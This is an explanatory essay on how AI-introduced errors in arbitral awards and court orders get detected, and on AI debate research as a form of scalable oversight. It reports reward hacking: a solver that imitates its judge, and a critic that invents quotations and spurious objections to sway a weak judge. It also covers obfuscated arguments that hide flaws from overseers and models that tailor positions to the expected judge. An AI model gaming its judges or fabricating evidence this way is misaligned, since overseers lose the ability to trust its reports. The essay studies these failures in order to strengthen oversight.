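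| Sound citations flagged | about 400 | about 64 |
| Share of flags that mark a real error | 2% | 9% |

These figures are rough, since a system can flag a quotation and a page number from the same citation separately. But even 9% precision could help an opponent. Looking up 70 flagged citations by hand is far quicker than looking up 1,000, although the system would miss four of the ten errors. An opponent who instead passed all 70 flags to the judge would waste the court's time and damage their own credibility.

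Somebody with access to the cases therefore still has to look up each flagged citation. Canada has a single free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of rulings since 2001. According to a Canadian decision quoted by Liu and colleagues, checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

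## Arbitral awards and judgments containing AI errors

An arbitral award in Quebec was overturned in April 2026 after the party that had lost a claim for C$1.2 million checked the cases cited in it. The arbitrator had cited invented cases in the decision that ended the dispute, so neither side could look them up beforehand. The losing party was the first to have both the text and a reason to doubt it.

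### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The Osman health centre houses and cares for adults under contract to a public health authority in Montreal. The contracts were signed in August 2019, but the first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted about C$1,225,000 for the time in between, according to the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A national agreement gave providers 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement. The authority repeated its refusal on 3 November 2021 and called it final. ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, sent the notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years after the deadline.

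The authority asked the arbitrator to dismiss the claim for lateness. He heard both sides for half a day and dismissed it on 8 August 2025.

A party in Quebec has three months from receiving an award to ask a court to annul it. ARIHQ and Osman filed on 5 and 6 November, two or three days before the deadline. They first repeated an argument they had made to the arbitrator, that a 90-day limit broke Quebec's Civil Code. The Code does not let people agree on their own limitation period (the time allowed for suing), and it sets that period at three years for a broken contract.

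The judge, Martin Sheehan, rejected this because an arbitrator's mistake of law is no ground for annulment, even if the law concerns public policy. He also saw no conflict between the award and the Code, because the clause set a deadline for giving notice, not for suing. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a clause requiring a building contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reads Sheehan's judgment as finding the 90-day period valid.

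Their second argument was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure, because he had let AI do part of his job. To support this argument, they went through the authorities in his reasoning.

| What the arbitrator cited | What the losers showed |
|---|---|
| An article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand | Nobody could find it |
| A 2005 Court of Appeal ruling on Montreal's blue-collar workers | The reference number belongs to an unrelated ruling |
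| A 2011 Superior Court ruling on Yellow Pages | The same |
| A 2002 Court of Appeal ruling on a school board | The same |
| An arbitral award on the Ste-Justine hospital | SOQUIJ, a legal information service in Quebec, confirmed that it does not exist |

Canadian rulings carry reference numbers, so the losing parties only had to look up each number and file what they found. The Ste-Justine reference resembled the number of one real decision, but that decision concerned a 30-day deadline in the Labour Code, while the arbitrator had cited his source for a deadline in a contract.

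The authority replied that without an expert witness the judge should not conclude that the cases did not exist or that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan answered that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities, and that the reference numbers were enough to establish whether the cases existed. He inferred the use of AI from the invented cases. Because the arbitrator had cited no other authorities to support his own reasoning, Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had handed over his decision-making power. On 22 April 2026, eight and a half months after the award, Sheehan annulled it and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted with AI.

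### An annulment without a proven wrong result

Nobody showed that the arbitrator reached the wrong result. Sheehan wrote that the breach had probably affected the outcome, because an arbitrator who had checked the cases might have reconsidered. This fits poorly with the first half of his judgment, because an arbitrator who had searched properly would probably have found the Court of Appeal's ruling on the 120-day clause and become more confident in the result.

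On the other side, the arbitrator was probably wrong even to call the 90 days an agreed "forfeiture" period, because Sheehan thought only legislation could create one. The judgment also records an argument that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently. Osman could therefore win or lose before the new arbitrator.

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) quotes the arbitrator's account from the trade publication *Global Arbitration Review*. He said he had written the award himself, based on his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", and did not check them.

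If that is true, no AI decided anything, and the judge's inference went too far. An AI system can leave the same fake cases in an award whether it writes the whole award or only adds footnotes. There is still a good argument for annulment. Sheehan quoted an older Court of Appeal ruling that reasons matter because people who judge cases often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who writes his conclusion and then asks software for support skips that test, so he would not have found out if no real case supported him.

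If the tool had instead supplied five real cases that he never read, he would have tested his first impression just as little. But the losers would have had only their argument on the law, which failed. Sheehan noted that a court cannot review an award even if it is "surprising, or even legally tenuous".

The outcome is the opposite of that in *CMS v. Argentina*, where the committee found errors of law but had no power to correct them. In Quebec, the judge annulled the award although he saw no error of law that he could act on or that clearly changed the result. He suggested that an ordinary appeal court, which can ask whether a decision is right, might let a sound decision stand despite a breach like this one.

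Courts elsewhere might not have helped Osman. Mayer Brown's lawyers explain that in England, a tribunal may have breached its duty of fairness if it relies on invented authorities without letting the parties comment. But the challenger must also show that the tribunal might well have decided differently without them, which would have been hard in Osman's case. A party can also lose the right to object if it could have found the problem earlier with reasonable diligence. A party that doesn't check its opponent's cases during the arbitration might therefore be unable to challenge a fake one afterwards, much like the man in the Californian pet-custody case. This rule can't apply to a fake that first appears in the award.

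The law professor David Horton doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award in the United States, because courts there generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning. He said this in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), two months before the Quebec ruling.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American case could have tested Horton's doubt, but the judge never reached the question. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games through Valve's online store, Steam, claimed that Valve had broken competition law and that he had paid about $3,267 too much as a result. An arbitrator heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected it in full in January 2025.

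LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. His lawyer, Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, gave three reasons: the arbitrator had combined the claims without consent, had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. For the last she offered several signs:

- The hearing took ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The final brief arrived on 23 December, and the arbitrator issued 29 pages fifteen days later, on the day he was due to leave for the Galapagos Islands.
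- During a break he had told the parties that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club.
- He wrote, without a source, that the gaming platform Roblox was succeeding with "more mature content like horror elements". Morrow said that Roblox is a children's game with no such elements and that nobody had mentioned any at the hearing.
- He also described a partnership between Sony and Microsoft and competition from China, again without a source and, according to Morrow, without any basis in the record.
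- A law clerk pasted the Roblox paragraph into ChatGPT and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. ChatGPT answered that its awkward phrasing, redundancy and overgeneralisations pointed to AI.

The clerk's question is the weakest of these. ChatGPT can't look up what it has written for other users, so it could only judge the style. People also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs, especially when they work over Christmas. The clerk had picked the oddest passage he knew of, which made a false alarm more likely.

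A flag from even a fairly good detector would be weak evidence. Suppose AI drafted 20 of every 100 awards, and a detector flags 90% of the AI-written ones but also 30% of the others. It would flag 18 awards written by AI and 24 written by people, so only 43% of its flags would be right. The clerk could have tested ChatGPT on awards that the same arbitrator wrote before ChatGPT existed. If it had called those AI-written too, its answer about Roblox would have been worthless as evidence.

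The uncited facts are better evidence, though of a different fault. An arbitrator who decides a case partly on facts neither side presented treats the parties unfairly, whether the facts come from ChatGPT, a magazine or his own memory. Morrow could have objected to that without proving who wrote the paragraph, but she centred her complaint on AI, which is much harder to prove.

Valve's lawyers attacked the weakest sign of AI use and left out the others. In a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*, they said the clerk's question about one paragraph was the only evidence. They added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration, for a letter full of AI-fabricated citations. They also said Morrow's petition attributed to an 1853 Virginia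 case words that don't appear in it. Eugene Volokh traced the words to an editor's note printed with the old report of the case. That mistake has nothing to do with the arbitrator, but it made the challenger less credible on careless citation.

Confidentiality also limited the check, because the award was private and ChatGPT is not a secure place for private documents. The clerk could use only a part that Valve had made public in another case. A losing party who wants outside help checking a confidential award may not be allowed to show it to anyone.

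On 9 December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition for an unrelated reason, lack of jurisdiction. A federal court can hear a request to cancel an award only if it has a separate basis for jurisdiction, such as a dispute between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California held that it could look only at the petition, which concerned an award of zero dollars. LaPaglia argued that his lawyers' fees would exceed $75,000 if he won a new hearing, but he gave no estimate, and the judge thought she could not count them anyway. The damages he wanted came to $9,800.16, even after the tripling that competition law allows.

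By then a state court in Washington had confirmed the award, according to Valve. LaPaglia had done what a losing party is supposed to do by noticing something odd in the decision, collecting evidence and filing his challenge three months after the award, but nobody ever ruled on whether he was right.

### Challenges without an invented source

The Quebec authority had tried to defend its award with two Canadian immigration cases. In both, applicants complained that it was unfair for officers to use a program called Chinook in deciding their cases. The Federal Court dismissed the complaints because the evidence showed that officers, not the software, had made the decisions. Canada's immigration department describes Chinook as a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' information more conveniently and contains no AI.

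Sheehan saw no parallel with the immigration cases, because the evidence in Quebec supported the opposite conclusion. But the evidence in the immigration cases came largely from the side whose conduct was in question. People who suspect that software made a decision usually have to rely on the decision-maker's account of how it was used, unless the software left a mistake that no careful person would make.

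Arbitrators could voluntarily disclose their use of AI. The American Arbitration Association, which now offers an AI arbitrator for some small construction cases, tells its human arbitrators to verify AI output and disclose their tools to the parties. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Both measures depend on the arbitrator's honesty, and breaches are hard to detect because the proceedings are private. Sarah Reynolds, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, said that confidentiality makes it unclear how widely arbitrators use AI.

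### The Payne murder case

Judges have also signed rulings that contain AI errors. Sometimes the errors come from a party's lawyer who drafted the order, as in the Californian pet-custody case and a Georgia murder case in which the prosecution wrote the draft.

A trial judge denied the defendant, Payne, a new trial by signing an order that a prosecutor had submitted. Folsom writes in *Bogus AI-Generated Case Citations Abound* that somebody had drafted the order with generative AI. At the Georgia Supreme Court hearing, the Chief Justice told the lawyers that the order had "at least five citations to cases that don't exist", and at least five more to cases that did not support the points it cited them for. Three of its quotations did not exist either. Asked whether these errors had been in the version she submitted, the prosecutor said that she didn't believe so and offered to look into it.

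The court cancelled the order and told the trial court to write a new one that neither side had prepared. It also barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and urged trial judges to read proposed orders carefully, because lawyers may have used AI to write them. Folsom does not mention whether the defence had noticed the errors, so the case can't count as either a success or a failure for the losing side. The prosecutor and the trial judge both signed the order with the errors still in it. Looking up every case name would have caught only about half of the bad citations, and might have made a judge or a defence lawyer trust the rest more.

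The remedy resembles the one in Quebec. Payne won only a fresh decision on whether to hold a new trial. Unlike Sheehan, the Supreme Court also dealt with how the errors got into the order. If it had merely sent the order back, the judge could have asked the same prosecutor for a corrected draft, with real cases and the same conclusion.

### Errors that leave no trace

Sheehan listed several risks of using AI to decide cases, including invented citations, biases absorbed from training data, a poor grasp of human values, and companies that refuse to explain how their systems work. Osman and ARIHQ could prove only the invented citations.

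| Error in a decision | What the loser might notice | What it takes to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case | A reference number that leads somewhere else | A database search |
| A real case that does not support the point | A surprising statement of the law | Reading the case |
| A fact that nobody presented | An unfamiliar statement | A search of the record |
| A claim left undecided | A missing answer | Comparing the award with the claims |
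| Strong evidence given too little weight | An unwelcome result with plausible reasons | Hearing the case again |
| A slight preference for one kind of party | Nothing | Comparing hundreds of decisions |

LaPaglia's case has examples of several rows. Morrow said the arbitrator never ruled on LaPaglia's separate claim over a defective game, and blamed the combined hearing, not AI. The arbitrator also refused to admit an expert report, which shows how easily an error can move from the visible rows to the invisible ones. The report drew on Valve's internal data and, Morrow said, put Valve's market share far above the level at which courts presume a monopoly. Valve's own expert used public estimates from websites and put the share at 22–23%. LaPaglia could at least ask a court to cancel the award because of the refusal.

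If the arbitrator had admitted the report, an AI system might have summarised the record for him and covered the report in two sentences. He could then have written that he had considered both experts and preferred Valve's. LaPaglia would have been no better off, and he would have lost a ground for his challenge. He would know, as losing parties often do, that the report deserved more weight, but a court would tell him that weighing evidence is the arbitrator's job.

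Invented citations may also become a worse guide to how much arbitrators rely on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if there were no hallucinations. Jeffrey Hamera, a lawyer she quotes, calls the Quebec award "kind of an anomaly" because the arbitrator had not followed the current practice of checking citations. Arbitrators who do check will remove the fake cases before the parties see them, which can take only a few minutes and doesn't require reading the evidence any more carefully. Annulments could therefore fall while arbitrators delegate more of the judging to AI.

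Bias is even harder for a single losing party to find, because no individual award has to contain a mistake. Suppose companies win half of their arbitrations against consumers, and drafting software that rates company witnesses as slightly more believable raises this to 55%. One consumer in 20 would lose because of the software, but nobody could tell which ones. An auditor who knew the original rate would need about 800 comparable awards to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

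A consumer normally has only their own award, and the others are confidential. A company that arbitrates every week would collect 800 awards in about fifteen years, and a very large company would do so much sooner. Such a company could then see the pattern, but it would be the party that gained from it.

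## Experiments in which one AI argues against another

Most people who lose a case never challenge the decision, and those who do can usually see only their own file. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have been developing a method called debate, in which an AI opponent challenges every answer. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, picks the winner. Each system is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes. The researchers wanted a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided, and anyone auditing a long AI-drafted decision has much the same problem.

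### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a debate game between two AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both systems see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers say has to be tested in each setting.

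"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs to hear only the objections that each side thought strongest, not a full list of points for and against both places.

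Counting prime numbers shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Its two subtotals have to add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half, and the opponent again picks a wrong part. After about seven splits, they disagree only about whether a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13. For primes below a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

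Irving and colleagues generalised this into a theorem. A judge who can only check proposed answers can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes working out who should win a length-limited game of Go. But real debaters don't play perfectly, and a human judge can be fooled.

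### Tests with language models in 2024

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. Two copies of one language model had the story, and each argued for a different answer over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked a quotation as genuine only if it matched the text. For comparison, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge questioned it.

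| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 48% | 60% |
| One AI adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two AI debaters | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but a more persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate. When people chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. Without the quotation tool, a debater could have invented a different plot and the judge would have had no way to tell.

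*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including maths, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with a debate than with a lone adviser across all the tasks. They did clearly better with a debate than on their own only where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Where everyone had the same information, the advantage was small or absent. Judges who could read the article did better still than those who followed a debate about it. The gain in the story experiment therefore probably came more from debaters finding the relevant passage than from their exposing bad reasoning.

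One variant in the DeepMind study closely resembles a challenge to a decision. The stronger model first chose its own answer, which was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. A copy of it then argued for the opposite answer. When the chosen answer was wrong, weak judges noticed much more often than when an adviser had defended it unopposed. When the answer was right, the objections made the judges somewhat less accurate.

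### When a critic helps

More recent studies have tried to find out when an opponent helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and let a critic agree or disagree with the solution. They tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score (the average of its F1 for right and for wrong solutions) by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

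The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the pairs that gained nothing, judges tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. In the successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further replies added nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added maths problems and found that the judge must also be above a certain level of ability.

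The results for human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6%. A lone adviser made no significant difference to accuracy. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

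Among the AI judges in the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Training by debate, and critics that invent mistakes

The studies above used existing models without further training. Irving and colleagues had proposed training models through debate, so that they learn to give answers that survive attack. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early attempt, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, brought no such gain.

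Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a stronger model to solve maths problems using only a weaker model's verdicts. The weaker model, acting as judge, voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. Without an opponent, the solver learned to win the judge's votes at the expense of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, it was writing comments that imitated the judge about 90% of the time. Its accuracy later fell while its reward kept rising.

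The researchers then added a critic, which earned whatever share of the votes the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy then stayed near the peak. That stability is more useful than the gain, because in most real tasks nobody has the true answers needed to tell when to stop training.

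The critic's reward depended on convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, whether or not it was. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same under either version. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which was useful, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. In trial runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words, which may leave too little space to explain a subtle error.

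With a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge attend to the maths again. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. These objections differ from the false alarms that GPT-5 raised over sound citations, because training rewarded the critic for them.

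According to Google DeepMind's blog post on the study, the finished system keeps only the solver's first answer. The critic helps train the solver but doesn't check its answers to real users' problems. Shavell similarly argued that the threat of appeal makes adjudicators careful even if few appeals occur. But human adjudicators still face that threat in their next case, while the solver no longer faces it after training. If a real problem differs from the training problems, no critic will object to a bad answer.

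### When neither side can find the flaw

In the example of the primes, the opponent could always tell which subtotal was wrong, but Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that an honest debater often can't locate the error. In their debates between people on physics questions, dishonest debaters could build long arguments that contained a fatal error nobody could find. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

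Their simplest illustration uses a number $N$ with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that $N$ is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast general way to find them. A version of the debate might run like this:

1. The dishonest debater says that $N$ is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and $\sqrt{N}$.
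2. The debater cuts that range into five parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Four of the claims are true and one is false.
3. The honest debater can tell from the quick test that one claim is false, but not which one, so it has to guess.
4. The dishonest debater cuts the chosen part into five again, and they repeat the process. After three rounds, the chance that the honest debater is still looking at the false claim is 1 in 125.
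5. The judge checks the small range that is left, finds no factor, and rules for the dishonest debater.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because an honest debater could probably explain to the judge why the quick test is trustworthy. They worry more about ordinary arguments built in a similar way. The dishonest debater picks a plausible supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, treats it as established, and repeats the step. The chance that ten such claims are all true is only about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly contains an error. But the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is, so cross-examination can't reveal it.

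The honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of equal length, so the judge cannot tell the two cases apart. The innocent prisoners in Garrett's study were in a similar position, because they knew the verdict was wrong but often did not know which evidence had misled the jury. A 300-page decision drafted by an AI could put a losing party in this position even if no one intended it.

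### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job so that it no longer has to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into parts, and the opponent, an estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses a part to examine further and must say whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The prover gains in proportion to the size of the error if it is right, and loses if it is wrong.

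Suppose the prover's conclusion depends on five claims, and the estimator can tell that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each claim an 80% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance without contradicting itself. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it probably picks a true one to split into five parts. The estimate for that claim was 20 points too low, and the estimator spreads this doubt over the parts, at 4 points each. After another split, each estimate is off by less than a point. The prover earns very little, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

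An honest prover can still win if it can answer every question its own argument raises, and if the argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \leq \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where a small $\rho$ marks a sturdy argument. In an example adapted from the paper, 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of them, so $\rho$ is 4. If the conclusion instead needed 300 separate steps, all correct, $\rho$ would be 300.

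An honest prover with an unstable argument loses, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every step. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. It would suit a finding based on many witnesses who agree, but it might reject a correct gas-field valuation that depends on each of 20 assumptions.

The method also takes much more effort if the prover splits a claim into many parts. The theorem's bound on the estimator's effort grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and over a billion for ten. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

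The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on reading questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover often broke claims into parts that had little to do with them. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, but they list the models' size among the likely causes and say that the results don't refute the method. They never tested the method against obfuscated arguments, so the question it was designed to answer is still open.

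### Two copies of one model

In most of these experiments, copies of the same model argued both sides, so they probably shared many mistakes. One Medicare insurer refused spinal injections because of a limit that isn't in the rule it cited. A model that had learned the same false limit would uphold the refusal, and a second copy arguing the other side might not notice the error.

A critic can be much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model gets 10% of decisions wrong. An independent critic that misses a fifth of those errors leaves 2% of decisions wrong. If the critic shares the model's blind spots on half of the errors, it misses all of that half and a fifth of the rest, leaving 6% wrong.

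Ordering a copy of the model to disagree avoids part of the problem, as it did when DeepMind's weak judges noticed more of the stronger model's wrong answers. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater that believes a falsehood isn't lying when it defends it. It could then argue as well as the side defending the truth, which would remove the advantage that Irving and colleagues counted on. The study found that models persuade better when they defend their own views. Because it used subjective questions, it can't show how often a falsehood both debaters believe would win.

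The same study, according to its abstract, found that models preferred to defend a position that suited the judge they expected, even when it contradicted their own earlier view. A critic with that habit might drop a sound objection because it expects the reviewer to dislike it.

Using different models on a panel of judges may help. Carro and colleagues had panels of judges discuss a case. When the judges were similar, those in a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than those in a minority with the wrong answer accepted the right one. On mixed panels the pattern reversed. Models from different companies can still share errors if they learned from the same texts.

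### How an AI critic differs from a human loser

An AI critic costs little to run and can object to every decision, so its record would not be distorted, as human records are, by which decisions get challenged. It would not get tired or miss a deadline. Barnes and Christiano also describe a form of cross-examination that no court could arrange, in which one debater questions a saved copy of the other. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since it was saved, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.

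Hopeless challenges take human losers time, at the least, and many decide not to bring them. An AI critic has no such deterrent unless its designers build one in, and if it objects to everything, its false objections can do real damage. Suppose 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and a critic objects to all 10,000. If the judge responds by correcting 400 of the wrong decisions but also overturning 5% of the 9,500 sound ones, 475 people lose a correct decision.

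Designers can reduce the critic's stake in disagreeing, for example by letting it agree without losing, as Elasky and colleagues did. But this may make the critic less useful. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, debate that permitted draws did no better than training without a critic.

The critic may also lack the facts. Irving and colleagues noted that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. In the Australian debt scheme, a student whose job lasted ten fortnights could have the same tax record as a worker who hid steady pay. A critic could have objected to the averaging, as Carney did, but it could not have known the student's job had ended unless someone asked the student or the employer.

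## Designing an audit that uses opposing parties

An audit can use what people like the Australian student know without waiting for them to complain, as long as the auditors also read decisions that nobody has contested. The auditors should first measure how many errors losing parties already catch.

### Linking a random audit to challenge records

Take again an agency that has denied 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, and has reversed 240 of the wrong denials after a challenge. To estimate the detection rate, its staff could do the following:

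1. Wait until the deadline for challenges has passed and reviewers have ruled on them all, since an earlier count would miss reversals still to come.
2. Draw 1,000 of the 10,000 denials by lot, whether or not anyone challenged them.
3. Delete every trace of a challenge from the files and give them to auditors from outside the agency. Two auditors judge each denial on the evidence the first official had, and a third settles disagreements.
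4. Look up each wrong denial in the challenge records by its case number.
5. Correct the wrong denials that are still standing.

Suppose the auditors find 100 wrong denials, and reviewers had already reversed 24 of them. The estimated detection rate is 24%. With only 100 errors to go on, the margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{100}} \approx 0.08,$$

so the true rate is probably between 16% and 32%. The match also shows what happened to the other 76. If claimants never challenged 70 of them and reviewers wrongly upheld 6, the agency should spend its money on helping claimants, not on retraining reviewers.

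The same audit separates two agencies with identical challenge records.

| | If 1,000 of 10,000 denials were wrong | If 400 were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials among the 1,000 audited | 100 | 40 |
| Of these, reversed on challenge | 24 | 24 |
| Detection rate | 24% | 60% |
| Likely range | 16–32% | 45–75% |

The agency can get a narrower range from the same amount of reading because it already knows which denials reviewers reversed. The auditors could read all 260 reversed files, rather than leave their number in the sample to chance, and 740 chosen at random from the rest. That would narrow the range to about 20–30%. Reading the reversed files would also show how many reversals corrected no real error, which is 20 in this example. Agarwal and colleagues recommend such a check for platforms, with readers who don't know how the appeal ended.

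However, they decided against matching case by case for online posts because the overlap between audited errors and reversals would usually be too small. If 2.4% of removals are wrong, as TikTok's figures imply, auditors would have to read about 4,200 removals to find 100 wrong ones, and do the same for every language and type of content the platform wanted to judge separately.

### Why comparing two lists of errors can mislead

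An overlap estimate, like the one for unemployment refusals, multiplies the lengths of two error lists and divides by the number of errors that appear on both. For the audit above, this gives 100 × 240 ÷ 24 = 1,000, which is the correct total only because the auditors chose files at random and noticed every error in them.

In practice, auditors tend to miss the same errors that claimants miss. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 errors are obvious, such as a wrong date of birth, and 600 are subtle, such as a misread exception in a regulation.

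| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all 10,000 denials | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reversed on challenge | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| In the 1,000 audited files | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Noticed by auditors | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Noticed by auditors and reversed | 20 | 1 | 21 |

The formula now gives 55 × 240 ÷ 21, or about 630 errors, although there are actually 1,000. The estimated detection rate is 38% (21 of 55) instead of the true 24%. A larger sample would not help, because the auditors would still miss the same kind of error.

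The formula can also overestimate the number of errors. Auditors who read only the file might catch misapplied rules, while claimants catch wrong facts about their own lives. The lists would then hardly overlap, and the estimate would be far too high. An agency that doesn't know which kinds of error its auditors miss can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

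An audit's organiser can measure how well the auditors find errors by planting some. The organiser takes copies of decisions that several experts agree are right and puts a known mistake into some of them, such as ignoring a doctor's letter or citing a limit that isn't in the regulation. They then mix the copies into the auditors' pile and count how many of the mistakes the auditors catch. Some copies must stay unaltered, because otherwise an auditor who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

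If the auditors caught every obvious planted error and a quarter of the subtle ones, the agency could adjust its counts by multiplying the number of subtle errors found by four. The 15 subtle errors they noticed would become about 60, and the one that reviewers had reversed would become about four. That gives 24 reversals out of 100 errors, which is the true rate. But the estimate of four rests on a single case, and chance could easily have made it zero or eight, so the audit would need several times as many files. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as the made-up case references in the Princeton citation test probably were.

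Errors planted in live decisions would cost claimants money, and a judge who cited a fake case in a real judgment would deceive the parties. Warning everyone would remove the deception but spoil the test, because people would read more carefully than usual.

Researchers could use closed cases instead, and compare opponents with neutral readers directly. They would put five errors into each of 35 old awards and hire two lawyers to read each one. One would act for the losing party, with a briefing from somebody who worked on the case and a bonus for each confirmed error. The other would get the same documents and a flat fee. The lawyers in each role would have 175 chances to find an error, which is about enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from 45%. Researchers would need more awards if some lawyers were much better at finding errors than others.

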